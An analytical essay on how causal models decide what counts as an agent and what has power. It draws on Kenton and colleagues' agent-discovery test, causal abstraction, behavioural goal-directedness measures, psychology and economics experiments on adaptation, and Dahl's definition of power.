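A thermostat still fails the test if we leave the temperature reading out of the model in the same way. Its rule will then appear to respond to the heater, because a heater that cools the room keeps the thermostat switched on for longer. But the rule will also appear to respond when the heater has no effect on the room, since colder weather is enough to keep the thermostat on. The second condition for a terminal edge excludes responses that persist when the variable has no effects. The language model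 passes because it compares the results of its options, so a system with frozen weights doesn't necessarily fail the test.

The same problem arises when the system is a person. Suppose a rule specifies what a student would do after anything they might ever see or hear. Telling the student about a new penalty wouldn't change this rule, because the news would be one of its inputs. Kenton and colleagues classify humans as agents because humans would usually adapt if suitably informed, which treats the news as something that changes the rule. This seems right for studying threats, but it is still the modeller's choice.

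### Which variables to include

An appendix to *Discovering Agents* gives an example in which one variable can be a chance variable, a decision or a utility. A designer draws a blueprint (B), which determines what sort of thermometer gets built (T), and the sort of thermometer determines whether the readings are correct (C). The graph is B → T → C.

One modeller includes all three variables. The designer would draw a different blueprint if builders read blueprints by a different convention, or if people measured temperature on a different scale. Under the test, B is therefore a decision, C a utility and T a chance variable.

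If another modeller leaves out the blueprint, the mechanism of T describes only which thermometers builders produce, not how they turn blueprints into thermometers. This mechanism would change if people switched from Celsius to Fahrenheit, so the test now classifies T as a decision that optimises C. If a modeller keeps the blueprint but leaves out whether the readings are correct, the designer seems to want a particular kind of thermometer for its own sake, so the test classifies T as a utility.

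Kenton and colleagues argue that this is not a contradiction, because the mechanism of T is a different object in each graph. They also think each answer makes sense, since somebody did decide to produce a particular kind of thermometer. In general, leaving out a decision turns its children into decisions, and leaving out a utility turns its parents into utilities.

This seems right, but it limits what we can conclude from a label. Suppose a head teacher decides which students to expel and a clerk sends out the letters. If the model leaves out the head teacher's decision, the test may label the letters as the decision. The model would correctly show that someone adapts the letters to their consequences, but anyone using it to identify the person in charge would wrongly pick the clerk.

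Kenton and colleagues give some advice on choosing variables. It should be clear how to measure and intervene on each variable, its possible values should be exhaustive and mutually exclusive, and no variable's value should logically rule out a value of another. All three thermometer models can meet these requirements, so we can't use the advice to choose among them.

### One agent or two

The number of agents can also depend on how much detail the model includes. In an actor-critic system, for example, an actor follows a critic's predictions of the reward. Neither the actor nor the critic has the actual reward as its utility, but the system as a whole seems to pursue it.

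This matters for incentive analysis, which uses an influence diagram to identify the variables an agent has reason to control. A variable qualifies if it lies on a path of arrows from the agent's decision to its utility. In 2019, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano questioned the method by pointing to an apparently reasonable diagram of the actor-critic system in which only the critic is an agent. The path from the critic's decision to its utility does not pass through the state of the environment or the actual reward. The analysis therefore shows no incentive to influence either, although intuitively the system tries to influence both.

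Kenton and colleagues reply that the diagram is wrong. Their test finds two agents, so a method designed for one agent doesn't apply. They say someone would still need to develop an analysis of what the two agents jointly try to influence. They also draw a coarser graph with a single agent, whose action affects the state and, through it, the reward. Incentive analysis of this graph gives the expected answer.

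Jørgensen and colleagues point out that Kenton and colleagues offered no argument for the coarser graph, and supply one using causal abstraction. This is a way of checking whether a simple causal model agrees with a detailed one. Each variable in the simple model corresponds to one or more variables in the detailed model. One set of functions translates the values of these variables, and another translates interventions on their mechanisms.

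The simple model is an abstraction of the detailed one if two procedures always give the same distribution of outcomes. One is to intervene in the detailed model, solve it and translate the result. The other is to translate the intervention and then solve the simple model. The abstraction is strong if every setting of each mechanism in the simple model also corresponds to some setting in the detailed model.

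Suppose action 0 leads to a good state with probability 0.2 and action 1 does so with probability 0.7. The reward arrives with probability 0.9 in the good state and 0.1 in the bad one. An accurate critic predicts a reward of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 for action 0 and 0.66 for action 1, so the actor takes action 1. A single agent that maximised the actual reward would do the same. If the two states swap their reward probabilities, the predictions become 0.74 and 0.34, and both the actor and the single agent switch to action 0. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the two models agree in general and that the one-agent graph is a strong abstraction of the two-agent graph.

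The agreement is limited because the one-agent graph has nothing that corresponds to the critic. Suppose someone fixes the critic's predictions at 0.9 for action 0 and 0.1 for action 1. The actor will then take action 0 whatever the actual rewards are. The one-agent graph can't represent this intervention, and the proof doesn't cover it. Treating the system as one agent is therefore enough for someone who can change only the environment or the reward, but the two-agent graph is needed if they can tamper with the critic.

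### Agents relative to a utility

Jørgensen and colleagues define an agent relative to a utility function and a rationality relation. For each setting of all the other mechanisms, the relation gives the set of rules that an agent with that utility function might adopt. A mechanism is an agent if its actual rule belongs to this set at every setting. Under best-response rationality, the set consists of the rules with the highest expected utility. A looser relation might also allow rules that are nearly as good.

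This definition makes everything an agent relative to a constant utility. Jørgensen and colleagues note that treating something as such an agent yields no false predictions only because it yields no informative ones. They require a non-trivial agent's rule to change, which excludes a stone because its rule never does.

The definition of a non-trivial agent includes some things it should exclude. In the recommendation system whose designers fitted the reward to past users, the rule for the reward changes with users' habits and is still a best response to a constant utility. The rule therefore counts as a non-trivial agent, although it doesn't pursue anything and fails the test of Kenton and colleagues. The definition works only if one specifies a utility that isn't constant, as Jørgensen and colleagues do in their examples.

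The choice of rationality relation can also determine whether two agents form one. Two people might each choose 0 or 1 and share a single utility, which is 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and 0 if they differ. Both choosing 0 is an equilibrium, because neither can do better by switching alone, and so is both choosing 1. A single agent in control of both choices would always pick 1 for both. Since the pair can settle on 0, the one-agent model is not an abstraction of the pair. If each person instead assumes that the other will adapt, both choose 1 and the one-agent model becomes accurate.

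Algorithm 2 has trouble when agents share a utility. Kenton and colleagues apply it to an assistance game, in which a robot tries to help a human whose preferences it can't observe directly. The robot and the human have the same utility, so the algorithm assigns all their decisions to one agent. Kenton and colleagues call this incorrect and suggest changing how the algorithm groups decisions. Abstraction offers a way to check whether treating the two as one agent is justified.

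### Can agents emerge from parts that aren't agents?

If the test finds no agents among the parts of a system, we might hope to rule out an agent at a higher level too. Jørgensen and colleagues prove a result of this kind (Proposition 16). Suppose the simple model is a strong abstraction of the detailed one, and S is a variable in the simple model. If the corresponding mechanisms in the detailed model never respond to other mechanisms, and the translation keeps different values of S's parents distinct, then S is not a non-trivial agent.

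Because the abstraction is strong, interventions in the detailed model can produce any two settings of the other mechanisms in the simple model. The parts that make up S follow the same rules under both interventions, so S depends on its parents in the same way under both settings.

The requirement about parents matters because a crude model can make a fixed device look like an agent. For example, a gate might open for a green card and stay shut for a red one, while the model records only whether someone shows a card. If more people start carrying green cards, the gate will open more often when someone shows a card, so it will seem to have adapted.

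### Countries as decision-makers

Jørgensen and colleagues also ask how well a model with a few collective agents can predict the behaviour of many individuals. They simulate five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, and each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizens benefit from some pollution by their own country but suffer from the world total, and they differ in how much they care about each. The experimenters then reduce the citizens' appetite for pollution by varying amounts, as a tax or a campaign might.

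The simple model treats each country as a single player with a utility of the same form as a citizen's. A neural network learns to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' preferences. The experimenters train it on 1,000 sets of changes and test its predictions on 500 others. As a baseline, they always predict the pollution levels that would occur if no preferences changed.

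They try three voting rules. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, citizens report their preferences, payments make honest reporting worthwhile, and the country chooses the level that maximises the sum of its citizens' utilities. Another rule chooses the median vote, and the third lets a randomly selected citizen decide. The table gives the average error in predicted pollution, added up over the five countries.

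| Voting rule | Error of the simple model | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism is an easy test of the simple model, because a sum of the citizens' utilities has exactly the form that the model assumes. An exact abstraction is therefore guaranteed to exist, and the remaining error comes from estimating it. The median vote is a better test because nothing guarantees a match, and the simple model still removes about 89% of the baseline error. Under a random dictator, the simple model does worse than the baseline, presumably because each country follows whichever citizen is selected and has no stable preferences of its own.

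This simulation is small, its citizens' preferences come from narrow ranges, and Jørgensen and colleagues present it as a proof of concept. But it shows that, with the same citizens, "the country decided" can be a good summary under one voting rule and a poor one under another. A claim that one country has power over another relies on two such summaries, one for each country.

### Criteria based on behaviour

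Some other criteria don't ask whether a rule would change. They build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which means explaining a system's behaviour as if it had beliefs and desires and acted on them rationally. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of description. A device description specifies the system's output for each input, while an agent description specifies a goal that the system pursues. They use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the system is an agent:

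P(agent) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

M_g is the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is an agent, averaged over possible goals, and M_d is the probability of that behaviour if the system is a device, averaged over possible devices. The formula assumes that the system is initially equally likely to be an agent or a device. The general version gives more weight to simpler descriptions. The answer therefore depends on the observer's prior assumptions, and Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence.

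Kenton and colleagues object that this can't work when a system has very few possible behaviours, because there is nothing to compress. We can check this by applying the formulas from Orseau and colleagues' grid-world experiments to the mouse. If the mouse observes nothing and goes right T times in a row, M_g and M_d both equal 1/(T + 1), so the probability that it is an agent stays at one half however long we watch.

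The result changes if the mouse sees where the cheese is and always goes there. A single goal explains its behaviour on both sides, while a device description needs a separate response for each. If the cheese is on each side half the time, M_g is still 1/(T + 1), but M_d is 1/(T/2 + 1)². The probability that the mouse is an agent is then 0.77 after 10 rounds and 0.96 after 100. These probabilities would be the same if the mouse had a frozen policy.

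MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the probability with a score for how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given utility than by guessing at random. To allow for imperfect agents, they consider a range of policies, from random to optimal, and use the one that best predicts the behaviour. Each of these policies is as random as possible for the expected utility it achieves.

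Suppose the mouse sees the cheese and goes towards it with probability 0.8. The best prediction assigns the same probability, and its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. The score is zero if the system's choice can't affect the utility.

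These criteria can reverse the agent test's verdict in either direction, as four cases show. The scores in the last column are for keeping the room comfortable, winning at Go and getting the cheese.

| Case | Agent test | Orseau and colleagues | MacDermott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat without its designers | Not an agent | Borderline | 0.69 |
| Frozen policy that plays Go well | Generally not an agent | Probably an agent | Probably high |
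| Adaptable mouse on ice that makes its choice irrelevant | Agent | Near 0 | 0 |
| Jammed mouse that always goes right, where the cheese usually is | Not an agent | 0.5 | 0.69 |

Orseau and colleagues follow Dennett in placing the thermostat "on the knife edge", since it is about as easy to describe by its reactions as by its goal. They also discuss AlphaGo's policy network, which can play Go well without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a long list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short.

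The adaptable mouse breaks ties consistently, so when the ice makes its choice irrelevant, it goes the same way every time. No goal gives it a reason to prefer that side, so the agent description still assigns the two sides equal probability, while the device description comes to assign a higher probability to the side the mouse keeps taking. After T rounds, the probability that the mouse is an agent is 1/(2^T + 1), which is below 0.001 after 10 rounds.

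A criterion that looks only at actual behaviour gives the jammed mouse the same score as a mouse that chose to go right because the cheese was there. Moving the cheese to the left doesn't separate them either, because a system that reliably gets the worst result also scores high. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a system a negative score. The jammed mouse would then fall to −0.69 after the move, while the adaptable mouse would stay at 0.69.

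The score provides information that a yes-or-no test leaves out. In a grid-world experiment, MacDermott and colleagues found that it fell towards zero as they made a policy more random. It also fell as they enlarged the target area, since reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of pursuing it. Their method doesn't require anyone to label variables as mechanisms, but it still depends on the choice of variables. Every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for pursuing its own actions, so measuring how strongly a language model pursues the text it writes would tell us little.

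Either behavioural criterion may be enough to predict what a system will do in familiar conditions. But it may not show whether someone would have acted differently if the consequences had been different, because two systems can behave identically until the consequences change. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might distinguish true goals from ones that merely fit the behaviour in one environment, but they leave this to future work.

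## Can the test be run on real people?

Kenton and colleagues write that their method reliably classifies humans as agents, because it is easy to tell people that the consequences of their actions have changed. This is a prediction, and none of the examples in *Discovering Agents* uses data from people. Psychologists and economists have run similar experiments, mostly for other purposes. Their results suggest the prediction is right, but only under conditions that are easy to overlook.

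### What an experimenter would have to arrange

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a student's rule for handing in essays responds to the penalty for handing in nothing. The experimenter has to change the penalty for the whole experiment, since letting the student off once would be an object-level intervention. The student has to know about the change and have time to settle on a new rule. Nothing else that affects the choice can change at the same time.

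That last requirement is hard to meet. If the school announces the new penalty to the whole class, the student's friends may start writing essays, and the student may just be copying them. Algorithm 1 avoids this problem by holding everyone else's rule fixed, which experimenters can rarely do with people. Instead, they compare people who face the change with similar people who don't, or compare one person's responses to two things, only one of which has changed.

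The student's rule is also hard to observe. In principle, we could estimate it by watching many choices under the same conditions, but people get bored and remember what happened last time. Most studies therefore average over many people. If an experimenter randomly assigns people to two groups and the groups then behave more differently than chance would explain, at least some people must be responding to whatever distinguishes the groups. But we can't tell from the average whether a particular person is one of them.

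### Levers and pellets

The experiments closest to this test began with rats. *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) describes training hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets, then lowering the value of the pellets by pairing them with illness. In outcome devaluation tests like this one, the lever delivers nothing when the rats return to it, so they can't learn from new presses that the pellets are now unpleasant. To press less, a rat has to combine what it knows about the lever with what it has since learned about the pellets.

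Moderately trained rats press less after the reward is devalued, while rats with very long training carry on pressing, according to *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018). Psychologists call pressing goal-directed if it responds to devaluation and a habit if it doesn't.

In a related procedure, contingency degradation, the pellets keep their value but pressing no longer changes the rat's chance of getting one. For example, if a press originally brings a pellet with probability 0.1 and the rat otherwise gets nothing, the experimenter starts giving it a pellet with probability 0.1 whether it presses or not. Goal-directed pressing then declines, but psychologists are less sure what happens to habits.

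Kenton and colleagues don't discuss these experiments, but we can represent them with a mechanised graph. Let D be the press, X the pellet, and U what the pellet is worth to the rat. Devaluation changes Ũ, so a drop in pressing is evidence for the edge Ũ → D̃. Degradation changes X̃, and a drop in pressing after it is evidence for X̃ → D̃.

Complete degradation also makes X independent of D, as the second condition for a terminal edge requires. An experimenter could therefore test whether the press is a decision by combining the two procedures in four groups of rats. Rats that dislike the pellets should press less than rats that still like them if the lever works, but equally often if it makes no difference. A gap in the second case would mean that the change in pressing wasn't due to what pressing brings.

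The rats must also know that the value has changed, and a change in their hunger isn't always enough to show them. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, experimenters trained hungry rats and then tested them when they were less hungry. The drop in hunger had no detectable effect on pressing unless the rats had already eaten the pellets while less hungry. Rats with more training needed more of this experience before their pressing changed. An experimenter who had stopped after the earlier tests might have concluded that the more heavily trained rats couldn't adapt.

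### Devaluation in people

de Wit and colleagues report five experiments, carried out between 2011 and 2016, that applied the devaluation test to people. They hoped to show that long training turns goal-directed behaviour into habit.

| Experiment | People | Task | How the outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 74 | Press a pedal to prevent a shock | The experimenter disconnected one electrode |
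| 1B | 72 | Press a pedal to prevent a loud noise | The experimenter removed one earpiece |
| 2 | 43 | Press a key to win coins | Some coins began to cost points |
| 3A | 64 | Press a key for M&Ms or Fritos | Participants ate one snack until they wanted no more |
| 3B | 51 | Press a key for M&Ms or popcorn | As in 3A |

In Experiment 1A, a white rectangle on the left or right of a screen warned of a shock to that wrist, and the participant had 750 milliseconds to press the matching pedal. The experimenter then disconnected one wrist and told the participant that it would receive no more shocks. Responses on the disconnected side fell by 74% on average, compared with 2% on the other side. Participants afterwards rated how confident they had been that the disconnected side was safe, giving an average of about 85 out of 100.

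This nearly meets the requirements above. The change lasted for the whole test, the participants knew about it and mostly believed it, and the wrist that was still connected provided a comparison. The participants also adapted without further practice.

De Wit and colleagues call all five manipulations devaluation, but the manipulations don't all test for the same edge. Disconnecting an electrode stops the pedal from affecting whether a shock comes, so the response is evidence for an edge from the shock's mechanism. In Experiments 2, 3A and 3B, the keys are still supposed to bring the same coins or snacks, and only the worth of those rewards changes, so the response is evidence for an edge from the utility's mechanism, the candidate for a terminal edge. None of the five experiments tests whether that response disappears when the keys stop working.

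People cut back more on the devalued outcome in all five experiments, and longer training did not reliably make them less responsive. In Experiment 3A, one group pressed about 1,900 times in one day of training and another about 8,600 times over three days. After eating their fill of one snack, the one-day group reduced its pressing for that snack by 0.24 presses a second and the three-day group by 0.40. Both groups pressed slightly faster for the other snack.

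Some people kept pressing for a snack they no longer wanted. This might have been habit, but an extra press took almost no effort and the instructions let participants press as often as they liked, so they had little reason to stop. Experiment 3B ended with a further test in which participants had to respond only for the snack they preferred. They pressed about 22 times for that snack and fewer than three times for the other. This suggests that much of the earlier persistence came from how participants understood the task.

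### Habits and the time allowed

Other researchers have produced habits in people. In a 2009 study of 31 people by Tricomi and colleagues, those who trained for three days were less sensitive to devaluation than those who trained for one. Experiments 3A and 3B both failed to replicate this result. Later, *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* described a mobile game in which longer training did reduce sensitivity to devaluation. The more engaged players were more likely to remain goal-directed, even though they had trained more. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports inflexible responses after a session of about an hour, but the experimenters had to exclude about half the participants from one experiment and 30% from another.

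Habits are easier to find outside the laboratory. De Wit and colleagues cite a field experiment in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn there, but not in a meeting room. They also cite a diary study in which a new habit took 66 days to form on average (range 18 to 254), so three days of pressing keys may be too few to form one.

Whether someone who acts from habit passes the agent test can depend on how much time we give her to adapt. Imagine a commuter whose train has moved to a different platform. She has heard the announcement, but she still walks to the old platform the next morning. Suppose the chance that she follows the old habit on the nth morning is 0.9ⁿ, which is 90% on the first morning and about 4% on the thirtieth. She fails if we test her over the first minute of her walk, because her rule doesn't respond to the change in that time,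 but she passes if we allow a month.

The two results don't conflict, because they concern different mechanisms. The commuter's response depends on how much time her rule has to adapt before we measure it, just as the slot-machine program's response depended on which rounds the change covered. Over a short enough period, the commuter resembles a program with a frozen policy.

The right period depends on the claim we want to check. If someone has three seconds to answer a demand, evidence that they would revise their habits over a month doesn't show that their answer responded to its consequences. A month may also be too short. *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits* describes an experiment in which people trained for five days to detect a target and then overcame the learned response with a plan of the form "if X happens, I will do Y". The same strategy didn't break smoking habits.

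### Users who know what a recommender learns from

*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people behave differently depending on how they think a recommendation algorithm works. Its first hypothesis is that, for some pair of algorithms A and A′, a user who believes the platform uses A follows a different policy from one who believes it uses A′. This has the same form as the definition of a mechanism edge, except that it varies the user's belief about the mechanism instead of the mechanism itself.

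The researchers built a music player, recruited 750 people to use it, and analysed data from 657 of them. Each person listened for two sessions of five minutes. Just before the second session, the researchers told some people that the algorithm would now give more weight to their likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song, and told the rest nothing new. Separately, half the participants knew from the start that they would get personal recommendations at the end, while the other half believed the aim was to find out what music the general population likes.

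The songs were random throughout, so participants' clicks made no difference to what they heard. Only the instructions varied. This is enough to show that participants' rules respond to consequences as they understand them, since people can adapt only to a change they believe is real. Using random songs also meets the requirement to hold everything else fixed, because a real algorithm would have played different songs to people who clicked differently.

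People who thought the algorithm tracked their likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average, while those who thought it tracked their listening time rated 6.4. Those who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more ratings than those who didn't, and skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds. Cen and colleagues argue that participants weren't just trying to please the experimenters. For example, the instructions about listening time didn't mention ratings, yet they led people to rate fewer songs. After the experiment, 53% of participants said they had probably or definitely changed their behaviour between sessions.

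The design is also relevant to terminal edges, although Cen and colleagues don't analyse it in those terms. Suppose a participant's clicks (D) shape a profile of their tastes (P), which determines the recommendations they receive (R) and how much they enjoy them (U). Telling participants what the algorithm tracks changes how they think P depends on D. Telling them that there will be no recommendations removes the link from P to R. If they care about the profile only as a way of getting good recommendations, they should then stop adapting to what the algorithm tracks.

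Cen and colleagues found no significant sign of this. They call it surprising that the information had a similar effect whether or not people expected recommendations. Taken at face value, this result satisfies the first condition for a terminal edge and makes the profile look like something people value for its own sake. Perhaps some of them did want the algorithm to understand their tastes.

There are other explanations. The participants who expected no recommendations still thought that researchers would learn from their clicks, so the profile had some effect, and they may have wanted to help. They may also have carried over habits from Spotify, or the experiment may have been too small to detect the difference. Cen and colleagues suggest that people who expected recommendations relied on likes regardless of their instructions, because they assumed that recommenders mainly learn from likes.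 The experiment is good evidence that users adapt to what they believe about an algorithm, but it doesn't show what they are trying to achieve.

### Taxes left off the price label

In the music experiment, people responded to a mechanism that didn't exist, but people can also fail to respond to a real one. Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009), in *Salience and Taxation*, studied a Californian supermarket where the shelf labels left out the 7.375% sales tax added at the till. For three weeks in 2006, the researchers added tags showing the price including tax for about 750 cosmetics, hair accessories and deodorants.

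Sales of these products fell by about 8% compared with similar products in the same aisle and with toiletries in two other stores. The tax had not changed, so customers who already took it into account had no reason to buy less. Chetty and colleagues estimate that a 1% price rise reduces sales of such products by 1% to 1.5%. A price rise the size of the tax would therefore have reduced sales by roughly 7% to 11%. The 8% fall is within that range, which suggests that most customers had been ignoring the tax.

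Shoppers seem to have known about the tax. When Chetty and colleagues asked shoppers which of eight products were taxable, the median shopper got seven right, but they didn't use that knowledge when choosing a deodorant. Telling people about a change may therefore not be enough unless they also have it in mind when they choose.

Chetty and colleagues acknowledge that the new tags might have put customers off for some other reason, so they also looked at beer consumption across American states from 1970 to 2003. Excise tax is included in the price on the label, while sales tax is added at the till. Increases in excise tax reduced beer consumption about ten times as much as similar increases in sales tax, and the difference persisted. The commuter adapted within a few weeks, but time alone doesn't seem to make people respond to a cost they don't notice.

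### What a null result can rule out

The response to excise tax shows that the price of beer affects how much people buy, but an experimenter who varied only the sales tax might conclude that it hardly does. A failure to respond may mean only that the experimenter chose the wrong change or announced it badly.

Even many null results can't rule out an edge. Suppose we pick 60 settings of the other mechanisms at random and find no response at any of them. If 5% of all settings produced a response, the probability of this result would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. We can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than one setting in twenty produces a response. But a response at a single setting is enough for an edge, and that setting may be one that experimenters aren't allowed to test. The shocks in Experiment 1A, for example, had to be "unpleasant or annoying, but not painful", and someone who doesn't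 respond to a mild penalty may still respond to a severe one.

A positive result can also be wrong. Algorithm 1 compares exact probability distributions, but an experimenter has only samples, which differ by chance. In the mouse's graph, 23 of the 30 ordered pairs have no arrow, so with one comparison per pair at the usual 5% significance level, we would expect about one false arrow. We can confirm a response by repeating the experiment, but repeating it at the same setting doesn't show what happens at other settings.

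None of these experimenters ran the algorithms of Kenton and colleagues on their data, and running them in full would require a large experiment. A graph with three ordinary variables has six nodes. If each node has only two settings, testing for arrows into one node takes 2⁵ = 32 combinations of the other five, or 192 for all six nodes. With 24 people per combination, as in the groups in Experiment 1B, the total would be 4,608. Kenton and colleagues mention faster methods of causal discovery, but these usually rely on further assumptions.

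If we assume the rest of the graph is correct and test only whether a key press is a decision, we can use the four-group design described for the rats, with 96 people. Two of the groups would show whether people respond to the value of what the key produces. The other two should show no such response when the key does nothing, so even in this small experiment, calling the press a decision depends partly on a null result.

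## What does Dahl's definition of power require of the person influenced?

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Robert Dahl wrote that A has power over B to the extent that A "can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do". This definition relies on comparing what B does when A acts with what B does when A doesn't, whereas the experiments with pedals, snacks and songs compared what people do when the consequences of their actions change.

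Dahl arrives at this by imagining two people who give orders to drivers. One stands on a street corner and commands everyone to drive on the right. Everyone does, but they would have done so anyway, and most people would think he was mentally ill if he claimed to have made them do it. The other is a policeman at a junction where most traffic goes straight ahead. He orders the drivers to turn, and they do, though most of them would not have turned without him.

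### Base, means, scope and amount

To say only that A has power over B is not very informative, so Dahl adds four details. The base of A's power is whatever A can draw on, such as an American president's veto or the jobs he can hand out. The means is what A does with the base, such as threatening a veto or promising a judgeship. The scope is the set of B's responses that A can affect, and the amount is how much A changes their probability. In the simplest case, A either does or doesn't do some act w, and B either does or doesn't respond with x. The amount of power is then

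M = P(B does x | A does w) − P(B does x | A does not do w),

where the vertical bar means "given that". If the Senate raises taxes with probability 0.4 after the president appeals for it on television, and with probability 0.1 otherwise, M is 0.3.

Dahl's main example is a student called Jones, who has a one in a hundred chance of reading *The Great Transformation* over the holidays. A polite request from his teacher doesn't change that chance, so M is zero for the request. The teacher then threatens to fail him if he doesn't read the book, and the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, so M for the threat is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. The base of this power is the teacher's right to fail Jones, and the means is the threat.

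M can also be negative. If a son would stay at home unasked, but always goes swimming when his father asks him to stay and mow the lawn, M is −1. Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, points out that the father can still control his son if he knows how the boy will react, by ordering the opposite of what he wants.

Dahl sets two further conditions. First, A's act must come before B's response. This order matters when we try to find out who is in charge. The president of a company may seem to run it because the top officials carry out every policy he announces, until we learn that the head of sales proposed each policy to him beforehand. Second, there must be some connection between A and B, though Dahl deliberately leaves "connection" undefined.

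### What the formula requires of B

M requires only that the probability of B's response be different when A acts. B doesn't have to know what A did, want anything, compare options or be able to refuse. Suppose a lamp lights 99 times in 100 when someone presses its switch, and once in 100 when nobody does. M is 0.98, the same as for Jones. The press comes before the lamp lights, and a wire connects the switch to the lamp.

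Dahl excludes the lamp only by stipulating that power is a relation among people. He grants that people ordinarily speak of power over animals and objects too. He leaves these out because, he says, human relationships are difficult enough, and the social theory he has in mind is interesting only when it deals with human relationships. These are reasons for limiting a research programme, and they don't identify anything Jones does that the lamp doesn't. B doesn't have to be an individual, since Dahl also counts groups, offices and governments as actors.

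The definition doesn't require B to comply unwillingly either. Baldwin (2015) notes in *Misinterpreting Dahl on Power* that it implies nothing about B's preferences and doesn't require compulsion. If Jones had never heard of the book and was delighted to learn of it, merely mentioning it could give his teacher as high an M as the threat did.

### Signs and causes

The difference between the policeman and the man on the corner seems to be the difference between causing something and merely accompanying it. Dahl saw this, but he avoided equating power with cause because he thought it would raise unsettled philosophical problems. He instead used conditional probabilities, which show how often two things occur together but not whether one causes the other. A storm is more probable when a barometer falls, but the barometer doesn't cause the storm.

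Dahl met a version of this problem in his own research. He and two colleagues ranked 34 American senators by their influence on the Senate between 1946 and 1954. They had no systematic record of what each senator did before a vote, so they used the votes as evidence of it. Dahl realised that a senator could then come top by guessing how the majority would vote and voting the same way. If the guesses were always right, bills would pass whenever this "chameleon" voted for them and fail whenever he voted against them. The difference in probability would be 1, even though the Senate influences the chameleon and he doesn't influence the Senate.

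Dahl thought the conceptual problem was easy to solve and only the data were missing. With a record of how senators behaved before each vote, one could treat the chameleon as having done nothing. But knowing who acted first isn't always enough. A teacher might threaten her class before every exam and at no other time. One student reads with probability 0.9 in the weeks before exams and 0.1 in other weeks, but ignores the threats. The threat comes before the reading and the student hears it, so both of Dahl's further conditions hold. M is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, even though the threats don't affect whether the student reads.

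We can correct this by replacing the conditions with interventions:

M′ = P(B does x | do(A does w)) − P(B does x | do(A does not do w)).

To find M′, we set the teacher's act ourselves, regardless of the week. If she threatens the class every week, the student reads with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. If she never does, the probability is also 0.5, so M′ is zero.

Conditional probabilities can also hide power. Suppose another teacher threatens only the lazier half of the class. Lazy students read with probability 0.5 if threatened and 0.1 if not, while keen students read with probability 0.9 if threatened and 0.5 if not. Half of the threatened students will read and so will half of the others, so M is zero. But the average probability of reading would be 0.7 if the teacher threatened everyone and 0.3 if the teacher threatened nobody, so M′ is 0.4. Dahl's claim that the absence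 of power is equivalent to statistical independence is therefore wrong in cases like this.

The interventions have to be object-level, meaning that they leave the students' rule for responding to threats unchanged. If the school announced that a coin toss would decide who got threatened, students might stop taking the threats seriously, and the experiment would measure a different rule.

Jones's figure is still 0.98 after the correction because Dahl assumes that nothing else relevant to Jones's reading has changed. This informal assumption serves the same purpose as the explicit intervention. But the correction doesn't add a requirement of choice, since M′ is also 0.98 for the lamp if we press the switch ourselves.

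Riker doubted that anyone could define power without taking a position on cause. He described power as potential cause, and traced disagreements about power to disagreements about cause. He compared five formal definitions and classed Dahl's as dyadic, because it compares two people at a time, and as close to "other-oriented", because it measures one person's control over another rather than over an outcome. If three people have an equal say in a decision and no influence on each other, Dahl's formula gives zero for every pair, while an index that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik designed for voting bodies gives each person a third of the power.

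Riker also finds in Dahl's definition what he calls recipe causality, where one event causes another if we can make the second happen by making the first happen. He considers this a weakness because a recipe takes everything else as given. For example, a monopolist who restricts supply will raise the price only if demand stays the same. A structural causal model partly answers this complaint. M′ is still a recipe, but the model can include the other causes of B's behaviour, and we can vary those too.

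### What B would have done anyway

Replacing conditions with interventions doesn't settle whether A has power over a person who would have acted the same way without A. Suppose Jones was already going to read the book for pleasure, with probability 0.99, and the teacher's threat doesn't change that probability. He may ignore the threat and enjoy the book, or the threat may spoil his pleasure, so that he now reads only because he is afraid of failing. It seems reasonable to say the teacher has exercised power over Jones in the second case, but M and M′ are zero in both. To distinguish the two cases, we would need to know why Jones reads.

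M measures how far B does what B would not otherwise have done. If A can exercise power without changing what B does, M can be zero in those cases, and we need something other than M to identify them.

The amount of power also depends on the baseline. Dahl compares A's action with A's inaction, but we could compare it with A's absence instead. Suppose a teacher is known for failing students who don't read. Jones would read with probability 0.99 if she threatened him, 0.90 if she said nothing, and 0.01 if she had never joined the school. The threat has an M of only 0.09 when compared with her silence, but it makes a difference of 0.98 when compared with her absence. Her silence alone makes a difference of 0.89 compared with her absence.

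In a mechanised graph, her silence is one value of her decision, D_A. Removing her altogether changes what happens to students who don't read, and Jones knows this, so he can adopt a different rule. Using her absence as the baseline therefore requires a mechanism intervention, whereas an object-level intervention is enough to separate causes from signs.

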